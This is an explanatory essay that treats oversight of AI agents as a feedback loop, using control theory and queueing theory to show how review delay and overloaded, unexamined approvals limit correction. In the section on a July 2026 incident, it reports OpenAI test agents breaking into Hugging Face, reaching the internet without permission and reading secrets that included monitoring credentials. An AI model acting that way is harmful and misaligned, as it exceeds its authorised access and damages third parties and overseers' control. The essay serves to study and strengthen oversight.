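# Time delay, bandwidth and the Bode sensitivity integral as limits on overseers slower than the AI they oversee

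## Oversight as a feedback loop

An AI agent is software that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Its overseer is the person, team or slower trusted model that watches those actions and corrects them. Suppose the agent acts every 10 seconds, and a correction takes effect 30 minutes after the action that prompted it. The agent takes 180 actions before the overseer can correct the first.

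*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how long a company's staff take to review and fix a problem after an automatic monitor correctly flags it. Agents can keep acting during that time, and according to the paper, even a couple of hours could have severe consequences.

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system by measuring what it does. In control theory, how well a machine's controller works when it reacts late depends on how quickly the disturbances come and go. It can correct slow disturbances well but can do almost nothing about very fast ones. At speeds in between, its corrections are so badly timed that they make the disturbances worse. Calculating these effects takes four ideas (the loop, frequency, gain and phase) and little more than school algebra.

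### The loop and its parts

Feedback exists when two systems influence each other. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes a controller as something that repeatedly senses how a system is operating, compares that with the desired behaviour, then computes and applies a correction. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. Because the heating and the sensor both lag, a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the set temperature. Otherwise the temperature would swing back and forth.

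Oversight of an agent has the same parts. The calculations need one measurable output, which in the running example is the number of out-of-scope actions per hour. Out-of-scope actions are those the assigned task does not call for, such as opening an account the agent doesn't need. The agent (the "plant" or "process" to engineers) takes 360 actions an hour in total, and the target is 4 out-of-scope actions an hour. The target is above zero because an agent can reach zero by declining everything near the edge of its task, and an overseer who notices that will loosen the instructions. A small positive target leaves room for error in both directions.

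The overseer (the "controller") reads the log and counts. This observed conduct can differ from the agent's actual conduct because reviewers misjudge cases, and the loop acts on their mistakes too. The deviation is the observed count minus the target of 4. The overseer corrects a positive deviation by tightening the agent's instructions or permissions, and a negative one by loosening them. The correction takes effect after a delay, written τ (tau), which here is 30 minutes. Meanwhile, events such as a new type of task, a misleading web page or an update to the model keep pushing the agent off target. The disturbance is the change in conduct they would cause without correction. If the count would go from 4 to 14 an hour, the disturbance is 10.

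### Frequency, gain and sensitivity

Whether a 30-minute delay is too long depends on how quickly the agent's behavior changes. If an agent grows laxer over two days and stricter over the next two as its mix of tasks changes, the delay hardly matters. But it may also go wrong for five minutes and be back to normal five minutes later, well before any correction arrives.

Engineers describe both the drift and the burst as waves. The period is the time a wave takes to complete one cycle. A full cycle is 2π radians, so the frequency, ω (omega), is 2π divided by the period, in radians per unit of time. The four-day drift has a frequency of about 0.065 radians per hour and the ten-minute burst about 38. Real logs are messier, but any such record can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In a linear loop, where twice the deviation gets twice the correction, each wave passes through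 as if the others were absent, so we only need to know what the loop does at each frequency. How close an AI agent comes to being linear is a separate and serious question.

The loop gain, L, is the strength of the answer. If a deviation of 1 comes back, after one trip round the loop, as a correction of 9, then L = 9 at that frequency. Write d for the deviation with nobody correcting and y for the deviation that remains under oversight, and ignore lateness for the moment. What remains is the disturbance minus the correction, and the correction is L times what remains:

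y = d − L·y

(1 + L)·y = d

S = y/d = 1/(1 + L)

The sensitivity S is the deviation with oversight divided by the deviation without it. With L = 9, S is one tenth, so the disturbance of 10 leaves a deviation of 1, and the agent takes 5 out-of-scope actions an hour instead of 14. The deviation never reaches zero because the correction is L times whatever deviation remains, here 9 times 1. Åström's lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) give the general rule that feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where the size of S is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1.

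On this arithmetic a stronger answer is always better, and L = 99 would leave a hundredth. Lateness spoils it.

### Lateness as phase

A delay shifts a correction in time without weakening it, and the same delay is a larger fraction of a short cycle than of a long one. Engineers call this shift a phase lag and measure it in fractions of a cycle or in degrees, with 360° to the cycle. In radians, the lag is ωτ, where ω is the angular frequency and τ is the delay. The course notes *Delay and delay margin* derive this formula and show that the lag grows with frequency without bound.

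Suppose a count swings with a period of one hour and peaks at 12:15, when the agent is least cautious. The overseer responds to the peak by tightening, but the tightening takes effect at 12:45, when the agent is already at its most cautious, and pushes the count even lower. The overseer sees the trough and loosens, and the loosening takes effect at 13:15, on the next peak. Each correction suits the conditions that prompted it but adds to the error because it takes effect half an hour later, when the swing has reversed.

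The formula for S survives this if L carries an angle as well as a size (in mathematical terms, L becomes a complex number). A correction half a cycle late has the opposite sign from the one the overseer intended, so L counts as negative. Consider an overseer who answers every deviation with a correction half its size. With no delay, S = 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Half a cycle late, S = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and oversight doubles the deviation. For corrections that arrive 30 minutes late, the same overseer gets these results:

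| Period of the disturbance | ω (radians per hour) | Lateness of the correction | Size of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.26 | 1/48 of a cycle (7.5°) | 0.67 |
| 6 hours | 1.05 | 1/12 of a cycle (30°) | 0.69 |
| 2 hours | 3.14 | 1/4 of a cycle (90°) | 0.89 |
| 1 hour | 6.28 | 1/2 of a cycle (180°) | 2.00 |

At periods below an hour, the figure oscillates between 0.67 and 2, because a correction that arrives a whole cycle late lines up with the wave again. The overseer would benefit from this only if the disturbance repeated exactly.

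If the gain is 1 and the correction is half a cycle late, 1 + L is zero. *Stability margins*, from the same course, identifies this combination as the boundary of stability, where the loop keeps swinging with no disturbance to drive it. With a larger gain, the swing usually grows with each trip round the loop. The loop is then unstable, and 1/(1 + L) no longer describes the deviation. But Åström and Murray work through a loop that returns a signal twelve times as large at exactly this timing and is still stable, so following a single wave round the loop is only a guide to stability. The proper test is the Nyquist criterion, which considers all frequencies together.

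In ordinary cases, an overseer who wants a gain of 9 against slow drifts therefore needs the gain to drop below 1 as the drifts get faster, before the lateness reaches half a cycle (180°). The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the gain falls to 1. The phase margin is how much more lateness, in degrees, the loop could have at that frequency before reaching 180°. Åström and Murray give 30° to 60° as reasonable values for the phase margin.

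An overseer can get a gain that falls with frequency by correcting cumulatively. For every hour that the count stands 1 above target, the overseer tightens enough to lower it by 1, and keeps tightening for as long as the deviation lasts. Engineers call this integral action, and Åström notes that if such a loop is stable, its deviation at rest must be zero. Its gain is 1/ω, with ω in radians per hour. The crossover frequency is therefore 1 radian per hour, a period of a little over six hours, and the gain is 9 for drifts with a period of 57 hours.

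The phase margin of this loop is 180° minus two lags. Accumulating the deviation adds a lag of a quarter of a cycle, 90°, at every frequency, because the running total peaks only when the deviation has returned to zero. The half-hour delay adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 radians, or 29°, at crossover. That leaves 180 − 90 − 29 = 61°, which is comfortable. (The quarter-cycle lag also means that a gain of 9 leaves about a ninth of the drift instead of a tenth.) If the overseer corrects three times as hard, crossover moves to 3 radians per hour, where the same half-hour delay adds 86° and the margin shrinks to 4°. *Delay and delay margin* gives a starker example, a simple loop that is stable at any gain without delay but only up to a gain of about 8.4 with a delay of 0.2 seconds.

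### Correction, prevention and audit

These calculations are about correcting an agent while it runs. Oversight can also mean prevention, where a fixed limit blocks an action or the agent must wait for approval, and audit, where someone examines afterwards what the agent did. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) sort methods by the same timing, as ex-ante, in-flight or ex-post. They call operational measures taken before or during deployment "control" and mostly keep "oversight" for later review and for policy, though usage elsewhere is looser. One of their examples of prevention is a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Review after the event can still be useful when the harm is reversible, as when a bank catches fraud late and can still reverse the transaction.

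The theorems apply only to oversight that forms a feedback loop. A limit that blocks an action prevents a deviation instead of correcting one, so it can lose time or work but cannot mistime a correction. An audit forms a slow loop if it leads to retraining or new rules, but not if it ends in a report that changes nothing in the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, which may use data from days or weeks and ends in recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system. Both are feedback, with a delay τ of minutes for the override and weeks or more for the retraining.

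A correction affects only what the agent does after the action that prompted it. A small S means fewer further out-of-scope actions, but it does not reduce the damage from the 180 that the agent has already taken. A rollback can sometimes repair that damage, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that rollbacks and emergency kill-switches might not be effective for AI agents, some of whose actions are irreversible.

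### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics of feedback developed in telephone engineering. Hendrik Bode set out much of it in *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (1945), published in a Bell Telephone Laboratories series. Control engineers still cite the book, for instance in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025). The Bode integral, also named after him, is the rule that suppressing some disturbances amplifies others. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) re-derive it in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*. Norbert Wiener's account of cybernetics brought feedback to a wide readership in 1948.

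Work that treats AI oversight as a feedback loop is recent and mostly informal. Gaube and colleagues describe in words a cybernetic loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. They add that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, build on a similar loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and list mistimed interventions among the ways it fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method to an AI system that monitors chat messages. It lists several causes of failure, including the delay between deciding on an update and implementing it, which may come from testing and deployment cycles or from approval procedures.

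*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves a guarantee for a controller with late feedback. Each time it learns of a loss, the controller adjusts a setting in proportion to the difference between that loss and a target, which is integral action again. If it learns of each loss at most D rounds late, the bound on the average loss loosens by only D/(t + 1) after t + 1 rounds. With one action per round and D = 180, this term falls to 0.01 after 18,000 actions, or 50 hours of the example agent's work. This agrees with the arithmetic of phase, because a long-run average is the slowest thing a loop has to correct. However, the average can meet the target while the hourly count swings far above and below it.

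## Measuring how late and how limited an oversight loop is

The delay τ is the total time taken by the six stages between an action and its correction. It can be measured by looking up when each stage ended in a sample of cases that reviewers corrected. A case is an action, or a short run of actions, that a person or a program has flagged for review.

| Stage | It ends when | Running example |
|---|---|---|
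| Logging | the action appears in the log | under a second |
| Detection | a person or a monitor flags it | a few seconds |
| Waiting | a reviewer opens the case | 25 minutes |
| Understanding | the reviewer knows what happened | 4 minutes |
| Decision | the reviewer settles on a correction | 1 minute |
| Enforcement | the agent is running under the correction | a few seconds |

The reviewer in the example spends 5 minutes on each case, so they can review 12 an hour. Each case waits for most of the half hour, and the agent takes another 150 actions before anyone opens it.

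In other deployments, most of the delay may come from detection. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed a team whose agent handles insurance approvals for clinicians. The team learns of some errors only from their consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients, so detection can take far longer than all the later stages.

Detection is also slow when the overseer looks for the wrong sign. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a run of one hour, the error would come at about 11 minutes and the symptom 40 minutes later. An overseer who waits for the symptom has already lost those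 40 minutes when the case joins the queue. (All 95 runs failed, so the sample leaves out errors that somebody caught early and repaired.)

Enforcing a correction takes seconds if it is a changed permission that the agent's software checks before every action, but can take days if it is a new version of the model that must first pass tests and approvals.

Some overseers read the log at fixed intervals instead of watching continuously. If the interval is h, an action waits h/2 on average before the next reading, and h at worst. Cases can then wait again while the reviewer works through the batch. Suppose a reviewer reads the log hourly, finds 10 cases that built up evenly over the hour, and spends 5 minutes on each. The average case is 57.5 minutes old when the reviewer decides it, having spent 30 minutes waiting for the reading and 27.5 in the batch. If the reviewer starts with the oldest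 case, no case is older than about 65 minutes when decided. Starting with the newest gives the same average, but the oldest case is then almost two hours old.

### How limited capacity becomes delay

The 25-minute wait occurs because cases arrive irregularly, even though the reviewer can handle 12 an hour and only 10 arrive. Three may come within a minute, and the reviewer couldn't have used earlier idle time to work on them.

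Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the effect. Write λ (lambda) for the number of cases that arrive per hour, μ (mu) for the review capacity, and W for the average time from a case's arrival to the decision on it. A new case finds N others in front of it on average, including the one the reviewer is working on. Each takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new case itself:

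W = (N + 1)/μ

If the queue is neither growing nor shrinking over the long run, the average number of cases in it equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays. This is Little's law, N = λW. Putting it into the first equation gives

W = (λW + 1)/μ

W = 1/(μ − λ)

With 12 cases an hour of capacity and 10 arrivals, W is half an hour. What counts is the spare capacity, μ − λ, and the delay climbs steeply as it runs out:

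| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time W | One case in 20 takes longer than | Agent's actions during W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 180 |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 360 |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 30 hours | 3,600 |

When a reviewer is busy for 83% of the day, one more case an hour doubles the average delay, even though a manager may think there is room for it. A second reviewer of the same speed, drawing on the same queue, would cut the average delay from 30 minutes to 6.

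The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that a single reviewer takes them in order, and that nobody gives up on a case. It also assumes that review times vary exponentially, with many short cases and a few long ones. If every case took exactly 5 minutes, the waiting would halve and W would be 17.5 minutes at 10 arrivals an hour. If a few cases took hours, W would be longer than the formula gives. The formula also applies only once the queue has settled, which takes about 11 hours of continuous work at 10 arrivals an hour and months at 11.9. The 10-hour figure is therefore better read as a sign of how little slack remains than as a forecast.

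Independence is the assumption I'd expect to fail first for AI agents, if a reviewer were asked to bet on one of them.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same day, so a disturbance fills the queue and slows the overseer when the agent most needs correcting. Suppose the 10 hourly cases are the 4 out-of-scope actions of the target plus 6 false alarms. A disturbance that raises the out-of-scope actions from 4 to 14 raises arrivals from 10 to 20 an hour, against a capacity of 12. The formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 8 cases every hour while the disturbance lasts. The backlog starts at 5 cases, so a case that arrives after one hour takes about 70 minutes, and one that arrives after two hours takes about 110.

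### What overloaded reviewers do

In practice a backlog rarely grows without end, because people find ways around it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) observed this at a mid-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

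Compared with early 2025, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. In the running example, a doubled load would mean 20 cases an hour against a capacity of 12. The company coped mainly by moving review to software. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

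He and colleagues measured delay at the 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten pull requests went from first commit to merge. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person wrote at least one comment, the same measure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through this slower review, not because reviewers had caught up.

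The study has limits as evidence about overseeing agents. It describes one company with unusually generous AI budgets, and the monthly figures for the slowest cases are noisy. A pull request also waits for approval before it takes effect, so late review delays the developer but doesn't leave a bad change in effect. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects and incidents. The finding that applies to agents is how reviewers behave when work arrives faster than they can review it.

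Having an AI review first may not help human reviewers keep up. *Level Up!* combined a survey with interviews of 24 developers who review a lot. Developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also links high volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review.

*On Autopilot?*, published in January 2026, found that in open-source projects, most changes people made with AI help closed without any explicit review.

 

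According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), such changes also closed faster than others, in under a day for contributors with little or no ownership of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, where people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. The rate for AI changes was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but that gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for much of it.

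Many deployed agents have so far run for much shorter stretches before a person intervenes than the agent in the running example. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and kept the answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than 5. At one action every 10 seconds, 10 steps take 100 seconds. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common the practice is.

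A step limit also differs from τ. If the agent stops after 10 steps and waits, a reviewer who arrives an hour later has delayed the work by an hour but has not allowed 360 further actions. If the agent continues while the reviewer reads, the step limit does not determine when a correction will arrive. Anyone measuring a loop should find out whether the agent waits or continues during review.

### Approval without examination

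A reviewer can always shorten the queue by examining less. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed at about half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show how carefully anyone read.

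Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why people approve what they have not examined. When an agent keeps asking for permission, its users stop paying close attention to what they are approving ("approval fatigue"). The material is long and technical, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and agree more readily if they see it before forming their own view. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

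Mitchell and colleagues add that, over time, the less often an overseer has to step in, the less they know about what the system is doing and the harder it is for them to step in well. Of the six stages, understanding therefore takes longer exactly when a case is serious. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it on other kinds of automation, and does not measure how large these effects are for people who oversee agents.

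Approving cases unread shortens the delay but weakens oversight, so measuring only the delay can make a failing loop look better. Suppose the reviewer in the running example examines only one case in three and approves the rest unread, cutting the average time per case from 5 minutes to 2. Capacity rises to 30 cases an hour, and by the queue formula the average delay τ falls from 30 minutes to 3. But only a third of the deviations now get an answer. For a slow drift, the loop gain L falls from 9 to 3, and the sensitivity S rises from 0.1 to 0.25. A disturbance of 10 then leaves 2.5 extra out-of-scope actions an hour instead of 1. If the reviewer approves everything unread, τ is close to zero, but L is zero and oversight has no effect on the agent's behavior.

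Delay and gain therefore need separate measurements. One way to measure the gain is to insert actions known to be out of scope into the queue and count how many lead to a correction. The test actions have to look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will give them more attention than the rest.

### Two delays at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates in unusual detail, in Coordinated Universal Time, so we can separate how long OpenAI took to detect a problem, to work out that its own agents were behind the intrusion (attribution), and to stop the agents.

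Data first left Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July.) OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and on 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

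| What OpenAI did | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | first data taken, 11 July 04:38 | alert, 19 July 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Attribute | alert, 19 July 12:03 | link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |
| Begin to stop | alert, 19 July 12:03 | first test runs halted, 19 July 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Finish stopping | alert, 19 July 12:03 | last related model version shut down, 29 July | about 10 days |

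Even the 8-day figure understates the loop's delay, because the alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face was already over, so nothing OpenAI did after the alert on 19 July could have reduced it. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the last from 14:14 on 13 July, nearly six days before the alert. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face itself ended the attack two days after detecting it.

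In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first halt, the agents read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and the like) stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The agent in the running example would have taken about 2,000 actions in the same time. The measure that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes starts when a monitor correctly flags a problem, so it would have included these hours but not the eight days before the alert.

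In an earlier episode, most of the delay came from a decision not to stop the test, rather than from a slow monitor or a long queue. On 26 June at 20:15, agents in the same kind of test gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service. An alert followed on 27 June, at most 28 hours later, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, nine days after the agents gained access, after their heavy use had made it unavailable. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

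An internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission around 26 May. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how significant the communication between agents was, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since begun to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause. Detection is complete in a useful sense only when a flag reaches someone with the authority to act, so the time until then counts towards the delay.

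Most of this chronology rests on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period ends before the alert, so no outside party has published a comparable check of the response. In an account of that investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. If each acted every 10 seconds, they would take 216,000 actions during a 30-minute delay.

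### Common errors in measuring delay

The average delay doesn't show how late the slowest cases are. In the queue of the running example, 37% of cases take longer than the 30-minute average and one in 20 takes longer than 90 minutes. Slow cases also come together, because they wait in the same long queue, so the whole loop runs late for a while. The overseer who corrects cumulatively has a comfortable phase margin of 61° at a delay of 30 minutes, but only 4° at 90. A measurement should therefore include the 95th percentile and the length of the busy spells as well as the average.

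Averages also leave out cases still open on the day of the count, because these have no completion time yet, and the oldest of them are often the worst. Cases that skipped review cause a similar distortion, as with the pull requests that made the company's overall figures recover. Following every case that arrived in a given week, including those nobody reviewed, corrects both distortions.

Automatic replies can hide delays in the records. Bots wrote about 38% of the review entries in the data of He and colleagues. A bot that answers within seconds would have cut the measured wait for a first review to seconds, so the researchers used the first response by a person other than the author.

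Another error is to count alerts as corrections. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed it. In one run, an agent in a simulated company gave its own account the name of a colleague it was supposed to contact, then sent its question to the wrong person. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, most of them spent waiting for a reply, and the account still had the false name at the end. A 30-minute loop would have responded 8 minutes after the run ended, and an alert alone would not have changed the name back.

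Enforcement is the easiest stage to leave out, because the ticket closes when somebody decides. OpenAI's responders began halting test runs on the afternoon of 19 July, but the company reported that it had shut down the whole model family's workloads only by 23 July. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The safest end point for τ is the first entry in the agent's own log that shows it acting under the correction. With many agents, the end point is that entry for the last agent to change.

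## Calculating what a late overseer can correct

Once τ is known, we can work out the best that any overseer with that delay could do. Imagine an overseer whose only fault is lateness. They judge every case correctly and always apply a correction of exactly the right size. The correction in force at any moment still answers the disturbance as it stood τ earlier. If d(t) is the disturbance at time t and y(t) the deviation that remains, then

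y(t) = d(t) − d(t − τ)

In the running example, what remains is the amount by which the disturbance has changed in the last half hour. (The overseer sees only the remaining deviation, but can work out the disturbance by adding back the correction that was in force at the time.)

Suppose a new type of task arrives at noon and raises the agent's out-of-scope actions from 4 an hour to 14. The overseer can't lower the rate before 12:30, when it returns to 4, so the agent takes 5 extra out-of-scope actions. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, gives the general result that, after a sudden jump of size 1, the ideal controller's squared error added up over time equals the delay. A more capable overseer therefore can't lower that total without also responding faster.

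### Swings shorter than six delays

To see what the ideal late overseer does to a regular swing, picture the swing as an arrow of length 1 that turns once per cycle. The correction is the same arrow, ωτ radians behind. What remains is the line between the two tips. In the notation of complex numbers, where j is the square root of −1, the late copy is the original multiplied by e^(−jωτ), so

S = 1 − e^(−jωτ)

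|S| = 2|sin(ωτ/2)|

When the arrows are 60° apart, they form an equilateral triangle with the line between their tips, so the remaining deviation is as large as the disturbance. Since 60° is a sixth of a cycle, the ideal late overseer reduces only swings with a period longer than six delays, or an angular frequency below π/(3τ). With a delay of 30 minutes, those are swings that take more than 3 hours.

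The table compares this ideal with the earlier overseer who corrects cumulatively and has a crossover of 1 radian per hour. Both have a delay of 30 minutes.

| Period of the disturbance | Size of S, ideal late overseer | Size of S, cumulative overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 24 hours | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 12 hours | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 6 hours | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| 3 hours | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 2 hours | 1.41 | 1.47 |
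| 1 hour | 2.00 | 0.99 |

The cumulative overseer starts to do harm when swings have a period shorter than about 6 hours, twice the ideal limit. On hourly swings, however, they do less harm than the ideal overseer, because their gain is so low that they barely respond. The ideal overseer is ideal for sudden jumps, but not for every individual wave. If all the swings were hourly, any overseer with a half-hour delay would do better to leave the agent alone.

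The more an overseer has to reduce a swing, the slower the swing must be. Even the ideal overseer can halve a swing only if the swing's period is at least 12.4 delays, and can cut it to a tenth only if the period is at least 63 delays. When τ is 30 minutes, these periods are about 6 hours and 31 hours. Halving an hourly swing would require a delay under 5 minutes. These figures assume that τ stays fixed. If cases take 90 minutes during a busy spell, the 3-hour limit becomes 9 hours.

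The limit does not apply to disturbances the overseer can foresee. If the agent grows lax at the same minute of every hour, the overseer can send a correction half an hour early and cancel the swing. Schuster notes that a controller with information about the future can achieve perfect control despite a delay, for instance when a robot follows a planned path. But no design can remove the first half hour of an unforeseen disturbance.

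### The textbook rule

For slow swings, the formula for |S| is close to ωτ, which reaches 1 when ω = 1/τ. From this approximation, Schuster and the course notes *Limitations for SISO (single-input, single-output) systems* derive the rule that the crossover frequency must stay below about 1/τ. In the running example, this limit is 2 radians per hour, which corresponds to a period of 3.1 hours.

Lecture slides for *FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (Automatic Control LTH, Lund University, 2019) give a looser rule of about 1.6/τ, the frequency at which the delay alone adds a lag of 90°. The cumulative overseer already has a lag of 90° from adding up the deviation, so their phase margin would be zero at 1.6/τ. At 1/τ it would be 33°, near the bottom of the usual range of 30° to 60°. I would therefore plan with 1/τ as the limit for oversight and treat 1.6/τ as the point where it breaks down.

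*Limitations for SISO systems* also explains why a loop's bandwidth should be read from S. Engineers sometimes read it from T = 1 − S, which compares the size and timing of the correction with those of the disturbance. In the notes' example, T gives a bandwidth of 1 radian per second, while S gives 0.036. The loop takes around 30 seconds to respond to a change, which fits the figure from S.

The gap is wider still for the ideal late overseer. Its corrections are always the right size, so T has size 1 at every frequency and the bandwidth measured by T is infinite. A team that reports a full-sized correction for every deviation is in effect reporting the size of T. It could have a perfect record on that measure while doubling every hourly swing.

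### A floor under random drift

Most disturbances are less regular than a single jump or a smooth wave. A common model of drift is the random walk, in which the disturbance moves up or down by a random amount at every step, independently of all earlier moves. The variance of a move, σ², is its average squared size, and the standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of one move. A correction takes d steps to have its effect, so with 5-minute steps and a 30-minute delay, d = 6.

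The correction in force now rests on what the overseer knew six steps ago. The disturbance has since made six moves that nothing in the record could have predicted. Variances of independent moves add up, so these six contribute 6σ² to the deviation. If the overseer also misjudged the earlier part of the disturbance, that mistake adds a variance of its own. It can't cancel any of the 6σ², because the new moves are independent of everything the overseer knew. Hence

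variance of the deviation ≥ dσ²

The standard deviation is therefore at least √6 × σ, or about 2.4σ. Schuster's result for a single jump gives the same number, because a random walk is a sum of small jumps and the last six are always uncorrected.

This floor holds for every overseer who doesn't know the future, whatever their skill or computing power. The argument assumes that corrections add to the disturbance and that the moves are unpredictable, but the corrections need not be proportional to the deviation. The ideal late overseer reaches the floor by cancelling the disturbance exactly as it stood six steps ago. Control engineers call this minimum-variance control and usually credit it to Åström.

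If σ is 1 out-of-scope action an hour, the best possible overseer typically leaves the count 2.4 away from its target of 4. This is a large error, but without oversight the typical deviation would reach 17 after a day and keep growing. The count can't go below zero, so the model is only approximate below the target. The remaining deviation is proportional to the square root of the delay, so halving it requires cutting the delay to a quarter.

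### How correcting harder backfires

Real overseers don't reach the floor, and trying harder can take them further from it. The cumulative overseer follows a simple equation. Let x be the deviation and k the strength of the response, so that a deviation of 1 lowers the count by k for every hour it lasts:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

The left side is the rate at which the deviation is changing now, and the right side depends on what the deviation was a time τ ago. The loop's stability depends only on the product kτ. If kτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the deviation shrinks to zero without overshooting. If kτ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the deviation oscillates around zero with swings that die out, and if kτ is above π/2, the swings grow.

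The upper threshold follows from two lags. Adding up the deviation puts the correction a quarter of a cycle behind, and for a swing with a period of 4τ, the delay τ adds another quarter, making the total lag half a cycle. At kτ = π/2, the gain for that swing is exactly 1, so the loop is at the boundary of stability.

With a delay of 30 minutes, the thresholds are k = 0.74 and k = 3.14 per hour. If an overseer makes 12 small corrections an hour, each can remove up to about 6% of the deviation seen half an hour earlier without causing an overshoot. The swings start to grow when each correction removes about a quarter of that deviation.

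The next table gives the overshoot after a sudden jump, as a share of the jump, and the typical deviation under the random drift described above. The last column comes from solving the same equation with random moves added, which gives a variance of dσ² × (1 + sin kτ)/(2kτ cos kτ).

| Strength k, per hour | kτ | Overshoot after a jump | Typical deviation under random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.37 | none | 3.4σ |
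| 1 | 0.5 | 4% | 3.2σ |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 3.0σ |
| 3 | 1.5 | 100% | 7.5σ |
| above 3.14 | above 1.57 | grows every cycle | no limit |

The best of these simple overseers has k = 1.5 and keeps the typical deviation within 25% of the 2.4σ floor. Doubling k to 3 makes the typical deviation two and a half times as large.

At k = 3 the overshoot is as big as the original problem. Here is how it comes about when a new task type raises the count from 4 an hour to 8 at noon:

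| Time | Count per hour | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 8 | nothing yet |
| 12:30 | 8 | the first tightening, which answers the count at 12:00 |
| 12:50 | 4 | tightening that answers the count of 8 at 12:20 |
| 13:20 | 0 | the last of the tightening, which answers the count just before 12:50 |
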